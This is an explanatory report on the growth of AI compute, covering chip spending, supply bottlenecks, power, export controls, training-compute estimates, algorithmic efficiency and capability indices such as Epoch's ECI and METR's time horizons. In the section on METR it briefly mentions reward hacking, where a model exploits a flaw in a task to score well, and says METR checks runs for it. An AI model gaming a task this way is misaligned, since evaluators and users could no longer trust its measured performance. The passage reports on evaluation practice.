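The compute a company can buy depends on how much it spends and on the price of computing performance:

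New capacity = spending on servers ÷ price per unit of computing performance

Epoch AI's price data cover chips but not the rest of the server, so the example below uses chip spending. It adds up the estimates for all tracked companies over the first nine months of each year.

| | January–September 2024 | January–September 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | $73.2 billion | $134.8 billion | 1.84 times |
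| Price per H100-equivalent | $21,500 | $14,000 | 0.65 times |
| New capacity, H100-equivalents | 3.41 million | 9.66 million | 2.84 times |

Spending rose 84% and each dollar bought about 54% more compute, so capacity nearly tripled. Most of the saving came from the switch to a new generation of chips. An H100 cost about $25,000, while a B200 cost about $37,000 but did 2.5 times as much arithmetic, which works out at $14,600 per H100-equivalent.

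Chips that cloud companies design themselves look even cheaper. Google paid its suppliers about $4,400 per H100-equivalent for one recent TPU, excluding its own design costs.

A weakness of the calculation is that Epoch AI uses one average price for each type of chip. If Nvidia raised the price of a B200 halfway through the year, the table would not show it. This matters more for 2026, when component prices rose.

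The year 2025 was probably better than usual for AI chip buyers. Historically, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The four hyperscalers plan to spend about 75% more in 2026 than in 2025. At that rate of chip improvement, they would add about 2.3 times as much new capacity as in 2025 (1.75 × 1.3), close to the measured trend of 2.5.

According to the formula, capex that grows 75% in a year instead of 66% buys only about 5% more compute. A new generation of chips arriving a few months early or late can easily make a bigger difference.

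Chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. That is about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including servers, networking, buildings and power equipment.

### Packaging and memory

AI chips depend on advanced processor wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All three have been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, but AI companies can get more of some much more easily than others.

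Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of TSMC's advanced packaging and of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), measured by value, but only about 12% of advanced wafers. Many of the other wafers go into phones and computers, so AI companies can get more by outbidding the makers of those products. They already use almost all the packaging and HBM, so they can get much more of these only if suppliers build new production lines.

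Epoch AI dates the first major bottleneck, packaging, to late 2024 and early 2025. By 2026 memory had become a serious problem, and its rising price was pushing up Microsoft's costs. Suppliers are expanding, but slowly. TSMC said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion during the year on new capacity, and customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in February that he expected "no relief until 2028".

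Memory also affects how much work a finished chip can do. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights that take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips needs about 0.9 milliseconds to read them all once. The rack can use the same reading to serve many users, but it must also read a separate record of each user's conversation, so the arithmetic units often have to wait for data.

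Faster memory can raise a chip's output without changing its score in H100-equivalents. For example, Nvidia's B300 has more memory than the B200 and costs about $6,000 more, but both count as 2.5 H100s.

The effect across the industry is large. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Agents are models that carry out long tasks, so they have long records to read. Counting H100-equivalents probably understates how fast companies can expand agent services. But a single year's growth cannot show an acceleration, and training depends more on arithmetic than running agents does.

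### Buildings and electricity

US data centre construction is still accelerating by one measure. *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (Downing, 2026) reported that this spending grew 73% in a year, the fastest growth in more than a year. The figure comes from the US Census Bureau and excludes the servers inside the buildings. Much of this construction will add compute only in 2027 or later, so it gives no sign of an approaching slowdown.

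The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power needed by the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. This figure is close to the chips' rated power and leaves out cooling, networking and other equipment. Including these roughly doubles the total, so the data centres would need more than 20 gigawatts.

Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, which slows the growth in demand for power. OpenAI's data centres had about 1.9 kilowatts of power capacity for each H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 and about 1.1 kilowatts two years later, a fall of roughly a quarter each year. Power has also grown more slowly than compute at the largest sites, where the record for power doubled every ten months and the record for compute doubled every seven.

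AI's total power demand has risen fast despite better efficiency. If the world's AI compute grew 2.7-fold in 2026 and the power needed for each unit of compute fell by a quarter, total power demand would have doubled. That would add about 20 gigawatts in a single year, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors.

It is uncertain whether the world can keep adding power at this rate. Epoch AI (2026), in a study for Google DeepMind, examined what it would take to continue current trends to 2030 and judged that the industry could probably overcome each of the bottlenecks it considered, including power. The study assessed what is possible by 2030, so individual sites could still open late.

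### Export controls on chips for China

The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, including the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's speed at 8-bit arithmetic. In April 2025 the US government also began requiring licences for the H20. Nvidia sold about 362,000 of them in the first quarter of 2025, 153,000 in the second and 17,000 in the third.

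This had almost no effect on the world total. Even in the first quarter, H20s made up only 2% of the compute that all the tracked companies sold. Chipmakers can use the factories, memory and packaging that are closed to Chinese customers to make chips for other buyers, so the controls may have left slightly more compute for American companies.

The controls matter much more within China. Huawei sold about 0.5 million H100-equivalents of its own Ascend chips in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2024 but under 4% of the world total. Epoch AI warns that its Huawei figures are rough. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. A large Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

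Chinese companies have found some ways around the rules. In late 2024, about 38% of the world's HBM, an unusually large share, went to buyers other than the four big American chip designers. Epoch AI considers this consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new US controls began. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $25,000 each, that would buy 120,000 H100s, or nearly a quarter of what Huawei sold in 2025.

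### What held up delivery in 2026

The clearest delay in 2026 was the late delivery of data centre capacity, which led Microsoft to cut its spending forecast. In February, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had listed power, land and the supply chain as constraints. Neither account shows how much of the delay came from grid connections and how much from construction.

Memory was probably the other main limit, given the rise in its price. Packaging may have remained in short supply, but the evidence that it was the main bottleneck comes from more than a year earlier. Money does not seem to have been the immediate problem, at least for the fastest-growing companies. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic by Epoch AI found that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to block the growth of frontier compute.

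Rental prices suggest that the shortage was real. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, although such prices normally fall as newer chips arrive. Anthropic cut some customers' usage limits at busy times. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold, although its demand figures are rough and mix large models with small ones.

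With demand that strong, buyers would probably have taken more compute if suppliers could have delivered it. The physical limits help explain why compute kept growing steadily in 2026 even as spending rose slightly faster.

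## Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

AI developers had more compute every year through 2026, but a model's capability depends on how much of that compute they use for it and how efficient their methods are. Both factors are harder to measure than chip sales. Leading developers rarely publish how much compute their models used, so most figures for recent models are outside estimates.

### Estimating the compute of one training run

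If a developer has published a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, the estimate takes one multiplication:

Training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. For each token, the chips multiply every parameter by an input and add the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (38 followed by 24 zeros).

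Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. The Chinese model Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion for each token. Training it on roughly 15 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta's model took, although Kimi K2 has more than twice as many parameters.

When a company keeps these numbers secret, researchers can start from the hardware instead:

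Training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Values near the middle of those ranges are 65,000 chips and 120 days, or 10.4 million seconds. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If utilisation was 35%, the calculation is:

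65,000 × 10.4 million × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 = about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The low ends of both ranges give 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the high ends 4.9 × 10²⁶, so the estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction even if 35% is right. At the typical rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $370 million.

The compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to estimate because the model spends much of its time writing out attempts at problems, and outsiders don't know how many it made. Chips also work less efficiently in this stage. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and considerably less for RL. Estimates of total training compute will therefore become less accurate as RL takes up more of training.

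### The trend since 2020

Epoch AI's 2024 estimates put growth in the compute used for frontier training runs at four to five times a year. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates growth of five times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval, four to six times, includes the older estimates, so there is no clear sign of acceleration. However, an average over six years would hardly show a change in the most recent year.

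Training costs have grown about 3.5 times a year, more slowly than compute, because each dollar buys more computing. Developers have also trained models for longer. Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and expects that growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months. Beyond that length, a developer would usually do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute per run would grow about 3.6 times a year (5 ÷ 1.4) instead of five. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

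They can't do that indefinitely. The compute sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, so if the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the new supply doubles annually. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. At 35% utilisation, a run of that size would occupy every chip OpenAI had at the end of 2025 for about three months. OpenAI has expanded since then and could probably manage such a run, but it would have far less compute left for experiments and customers.

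### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each new generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new techniques for training models to reason. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later stages. The new techniques let them cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In a simplified example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training would now need $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training.

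OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and the result would presumably have been even better. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Larger models make experiments slower and more expensive, good RL problems take time to design, and Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding.

OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion in 2025, and GPT-5 improved on its predecessor, although the size of the company's main training run alone would have suggested a slowdown. The size of a training run can also overstate progress. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most leading models without clearly outperforming them. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most 1.6 times a year, compared with fivefold a year for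 the largest runs.

It isn't obvious what to count as a model's training compute. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and the smaller model's total is much higher if it includes the compute used to train the large model. Epoch AI also points out that a unit of compute probably yields more capability in reasoning training than in pretraining, so two models just under a rule's compute threshold could differ a lot in what they can do.

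Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute used for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If reasoning training began at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months. After that, it could grow only if the total training budget grew too. Epoch therefore predicted that training GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

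Anthropic's models have not followed that path so far. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which attributes the figure to Anthropic's chief science officer. That is below even the low-end estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. A few Claude models may have taken much more compute, most likely the biggest ones.

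### How developers divide their compute

AI developers use compute for the final training runs that produce their released models, for other research and development (R&D), and for serving users (inference). The table shows some of the best available figures for spending on each.

| Developer and period | R&D compute, including final runs | Serving users | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
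| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half of the total | about half of the total | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | – |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | – | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | – | 12.3% |

OpenAI spent about 7% of its 2024 compute spending on final training runs. Two-thirds paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research, and a little over a quarter paid for serving users. These figures come from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors, which included projections for the end of the year.

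The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with estimates of what each company's released models cost to train. MiniMax's figures fit the idea that a company behind the frontier needs fewer experiments because it can copy what already works, but Z.ai's don't. The share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending that went to training released models would also drop to about 12% without its video models, so three companies are too few to settle the question.

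These shares all measure spending. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and gaps between tests. If final runs reach 35% utilisation and other R&D only 20%, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 16% of its R&D operations in 2024, which is still a small minority, compared with 9.6% of the cost.

The split of training compute between pretraining and RL is much less certain. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model.

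As AI products have grown, a larger share of compute has gone to serving users rather than to research. At OpenAI, serving users took about a quarter of compute spending in 2024 and, Epoch AI estimates, about half of compute in 2025. OpenAI's research compute still grew because its total compute more than quadrupled during 2025. Applying each year's split to the totals suggests that research compute roughly tripled.

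Anthropic has begun to publish some data on how it uses its compute. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures that would let the public follow the pace of AI development. The company estimated that in one week of July, AI-driven research took about 12% of its R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week of data can't show a trend, but regular figures would be more informative than the size of the largest training run.

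Growth in Anthropic's total compute spending may be accelerating. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts that spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's training and inference costs for 2025 add up to $6.8 billion, which implies growth of about four times a year from 2023 to 2025 and nearly five times a year since. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. The evidence of acceleration is weak because the 2025 figure comes from Epoch AI, which relied on company projections made before the year was over, and the 2026 figure may include infrastructure that the 2025 figure left out.

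### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁴, efficiency has risen fivefold. Researchers combine it with physical compute, the operations the chips actually carry out:

Effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

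Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of a chosen earlier year. It can rise while physical compute falls. If a developer halves the physical compute it uses for a training run but its methods become six times as efficient, effective compute triples.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of the yearly gain, using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. Most of that data is now old. They measured how well each model predicted standard collections of text, then fitted a curve to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of later methods. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a gain of 2.8 times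 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues in 2025, gives a higher figure of about six times a year, with a wide interval. It uses benchmark scores instead of text prediction. Models soon get nearly everything right on older benchmarks, so no single benchmark covers the whole period. The study therefore estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on one shared scale, then estimates how much less compute later models needed to reach the same capability.

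In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations to measure how much compute each one saved. They compared the savings with the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by the 2024 estimate. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10, and they judged from other research that the remaining ones added less than another factor of 10, which left more than 99% of the implied gain unexplained.

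Experiments with models of different sizes accounted for most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM. Its advantage was modest in small models but grew with compute. Extrapolated to frontier scale, the total efficiency gain was 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute if physical compute grows fivefold |
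|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times | 14 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | about 6 times | about 30 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | at most 1.5 times | at most 8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.2 times | 11 times |

The two rows for Gundlach and colleagues spread their totals evenly over 11 years, although much of the gain came from a single design change.

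### Why the estimates differ

The gap between 2.8 and six comes partly from what each study counts as performance. Text prediction mostly reflects pretraining, while benchmark scores also improve with reasoning training, better-chosen data and practice on problems like those in the test. If reasoning training did replace nine-tenths of pretraining, that alone was worth more than two years of progress at the older rate. The higher figure may therefore include a one-off jump. The difference between the two figures doesn't prove that algorithmic progress has doubled in speed, because the studies cover different periods and use different methods.

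Another weakness of these statistical estimates is that newer models have usually also been bigger, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement came from algorithmic progress and how much from extra compute. A modest change in the assumed benefit of extra compute can shift a large part of the estimated gain from one to the other.

The work by Gundlach and colleagues raises a deeper difficulty, because it implies that efficiency depends on the scale of the training run. Suppose a new method needs half as much compute as the old one in a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP, a quarter as much at 10²⁰, an eighth at 10²² and a sixteenth at 10²⁴. A developer that adopts the method at 10²⁰ and then scales up to 10²⁴ will see its efficiency advantage rise from fourfold to sixteenfold without inventing anything. The formula for effective compute treats physical compute and efficiency as separate, but in this example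 increasing physical compute also increases efficiency.

If the gains depend on scale, slowing AI down by limiting the size of training runs would also hold back part of the measured progress in algorithms. The evidence in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) seems to point the other way. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in the pretraining of the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Half of them would have been possible under a cap as strict as eight H100 chips, so he concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

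The two results are compatible, because inventing a method and benefiting from it can take very different amounts of compute. Google researchers trained the original transformer on eight chips in 2017, but its largest benefits came in models thousands of times bigger. A cap on large training runs would probably still allow many inventions but reduce what developers gain from them.

### Experiments and recent gains in efficiency

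Developers find better methods by testing ideas, so compute for experiments is an input to algorithmic efficiency. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With the same amount of labour, four times the R&D compute makes progress about 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45). Labour here includes work done by AI. More compute helps little without enough ideas to test. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to buy more compute for them, so the two inputs tend to rise together and it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

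The model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which would slow progress. Barnett found that the compute required for the more resource-intensive innovations doubled each year. OpenAI's R&D compute roughly tripled in 2025, so by this rough estimate the company could run about one and a half times as many large experiments as the year before. That would favour somewhat faster algorithmic progress, provided good ideas did not run short.

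The evidence from 2026 is indirect but fits a continued rise in efficiency. A typical Claude model from that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, compared with about 2.3 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5. If such a model only matched GPT-4.5, efficiency would have risen at least 2.3-fold in one to two years. The gain must be larger for any model that is clearly better, but how much larger depends on how much compute the same model would have needed with the methods of early 2025, which nobody has tested.

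Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, could give a cleaner estimate for the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on RL. However, researchers would also need to know each model's training compute to calculate the efficiency gain from a fall in loss.

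## Capability indices and whether their trend has steepened

Spending, compute and better methods matter here only because of the models they produce. Measuring how fast those models improve requires a scale that covers both weak and strong ones, and a single benchmark rarely does so for long. The best models soon get nearly everything right, while a benchmark hard enough for them can't distinguish between older models, which all score near zero.

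The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks, while METR's time horizon uses one collection of tasks, which take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Both measures suggest that progress sped up in 2024, and neither shows a clear second speed-up in 2026.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study behind the sixfold estimate of yearly efficiency gains. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve:

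Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. For a single question, the same formula gives the chance of a correct answer.

If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of capability raises the score to 73%, two raise it to 88% and three to 95%. Each step is the same gain in capability, although the score rises less each time. If α is 2, one unit of capability raises the score from 50% to 88%.

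Software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses by searching for the set of values that best reproduces the whole table of benchmark scores. An old model and a new one with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third model that was tested on some of each one's benchmarks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, but notes that the typical model was tested on only a minority of the benchmarks, so there are fewer of these links than the totals suggest.

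The results are in arbitrary units, which Epoch AI rescales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. An earlier version of the index gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. The scores therefore don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. Rates of change are safer to compare. If the index rises 8 points a year and later 16, different reference scores would change both numbers, but the second would still be twice the first.

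### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure of task length, the 50% time horizon. The version METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Software scores every attempt.

METR first times how long people take to do each task. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. A task typically gets about four human attempts. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no usable timings and rely on an expert's estimate instead.

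The AI then attempts each task six times. METR checks the runs for reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and fits this curve to the results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. The left side is the log-odds of success, which fall by b each time the task length doubles. Suppose a model has a = 4 and b = 0.5. Its log-odds are zero, a 50% chance of success, when log₂(t) is 8, so its time horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. It succeeds on 73% of 64-minute tasks and 27% of 17-hour tasks. Its success rate is 80% on tasks of about 37 minutes, so a user who needs that reliability would get a horizon only about one-seventh as long.

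A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

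### The trend break in 2024

To check whether the trend in the ECI had changed, Epoch AI took the 17 models, out of 149, that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a single date, trying 5,000 possible dates, and the best fit had them meeting on 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

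Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, because they have more parameters. Epoch therefore compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The two-line fit did better on both, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7.

The small example below uses scores from the data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. Each model set a record among models of its kind.

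| Model | Release | ECI | Points a year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 15 |

A straight line from GPT-4's score to Claude Fable 5's rises 11.2 points a year, but it puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 140.4, more than ten points above its actual score. A line that bends at Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits much better. It rises 3 points a year before that model and 16.5 after, and it misses o1 by 4.5 points and GPT-5.2 Pro by less than one.

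The example makes the speed-up look bigger than Epoch's 1.85 because it starts with GPT-4, which was well ahead of other models at the time, while Epoch's calculation starts with models from late 2021. The record rose nearly 15 points between December 2021 and March 2022, then only about eight in the next two years. The "before" rate averages a rapid rise and a very slow one, so it depends heavily on where the data begin.

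The table also shows that progress was fastest in the half-year when reasoning models appeared, then settled at 13 to 15 points a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and found that the record for reasoning models had risen 14 points a year, against 6 for the others. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other when the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so there was a one-off jump as well as a steeper slope.

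The jump explains why Epoch dates the bend to before the first reasoning models came out. Its best estimate is five months before their release, and its 90% interval, from March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before then. Epoch's analysis required the two lines to meet, which left no room for a jump. The line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the other line in early February 2024, so a fit with this constraint puts the bend too early. No separate cause in the spring of 2024 is needed to explain the date.

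Since then the line has been roughly straight. Claude Fable 5 still held the record in the September data with 162.5, which is 2 points below the trend's mid-August value of 164.5 but within Epoch's 90% range for a new record at that date (161.2 to 169.9). Anthropic may be an exception. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the company's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since that month as before.

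METR's time horizons also grew faster in the later years. METR calculated the doubling time for three periods, once with its original tasks and once with the larger set from January 2026.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, 2026 tasks | Yearly growth, 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
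| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The periods overlap, so the contrast between early and late growth is sharper than the table suggests. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for old versions of GPT-4 fell and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The 89-day figure rests on two years of models and is the least certain. Epoch AI applied its two-line method to METR's data and found a speed-up of about 40% in October 2024, a month after the first reasoning models were released.

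### Epoch's test of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. In WeirdML V2, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools.

To test the curves on the ECI, Epoch first fits each one to the scores up to June 2024 and uses it to predict later scores. It then adds the next AI model's score to the training data, refits the curves and predicts again, continuing until the data run out. Statisticians call this expanding-window cross-validation.

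The main result is each curve's error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch squares the misses, averages them and takes the square root, so large misses count for more. Misses of 1, 2 and 5 points, for example, give an error of 3.2, compared with a plain average of 2.7. Epoch chose the six-month period in advance. A shorter period would hardly test a forecast, and a longer one would leave few models to check it against.

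More frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose a developer's best internal model gains one index point a month. If the developer releases a model once a year, its best public model trails the internal one by six points on average. If it releases one every month, the average gap is only half a point. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would therefore raise the average public score by 5.5 points without any speedup in research.

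Epoch corrected for this by drawing straight lines between successive records to get a value for every day. It also averaged the errors over days, so that a month with five releases counted no more than a month with one. In another version, it kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its overall conclusions held each time.

On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted best, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. This approach had some benefit of hindsight, because Epoch chose the split in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning models mattered.

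Several other curves did almost as well as the top-ranked one. Epoch checked whether the ranking changed when it left out individual models or blocks of days. Some of these curves bend upwards continuously, so in April the data fitted either a single break or an ongoing acceleration. Scores from the following months slightly favour a single break, because a continuing acceleration should have carried the record score above the straight line by August, and it was a little below.

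Only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. This could be because the benchmark sets tight limits, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently trained their models. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change in the trend.

### Saturation and METR's November update

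By early 2026 METR had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. About a month later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at roughly 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the wide interval to the shortage of hard tasks. At one doubling every 131 days, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about 16 months.

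A test can measure the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks. Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Lewis found that each six-percentage-point gain on the whole suite corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a model that scores 88% has room for only about two more doublings before reaching 100%.

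Near the top of the range, better results on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon. Lewis reports that Claude Opus 4.6's estimate would have fallen by about 25% if it had passed all the short tasks it failed. The fitted curve would have been steeper, so it would have dropped through 50% at a shorter task length. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

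In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time horizons and introduced a new index, the MCI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. Growth was still exponential. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task lengths were doubling every 3.6 months.

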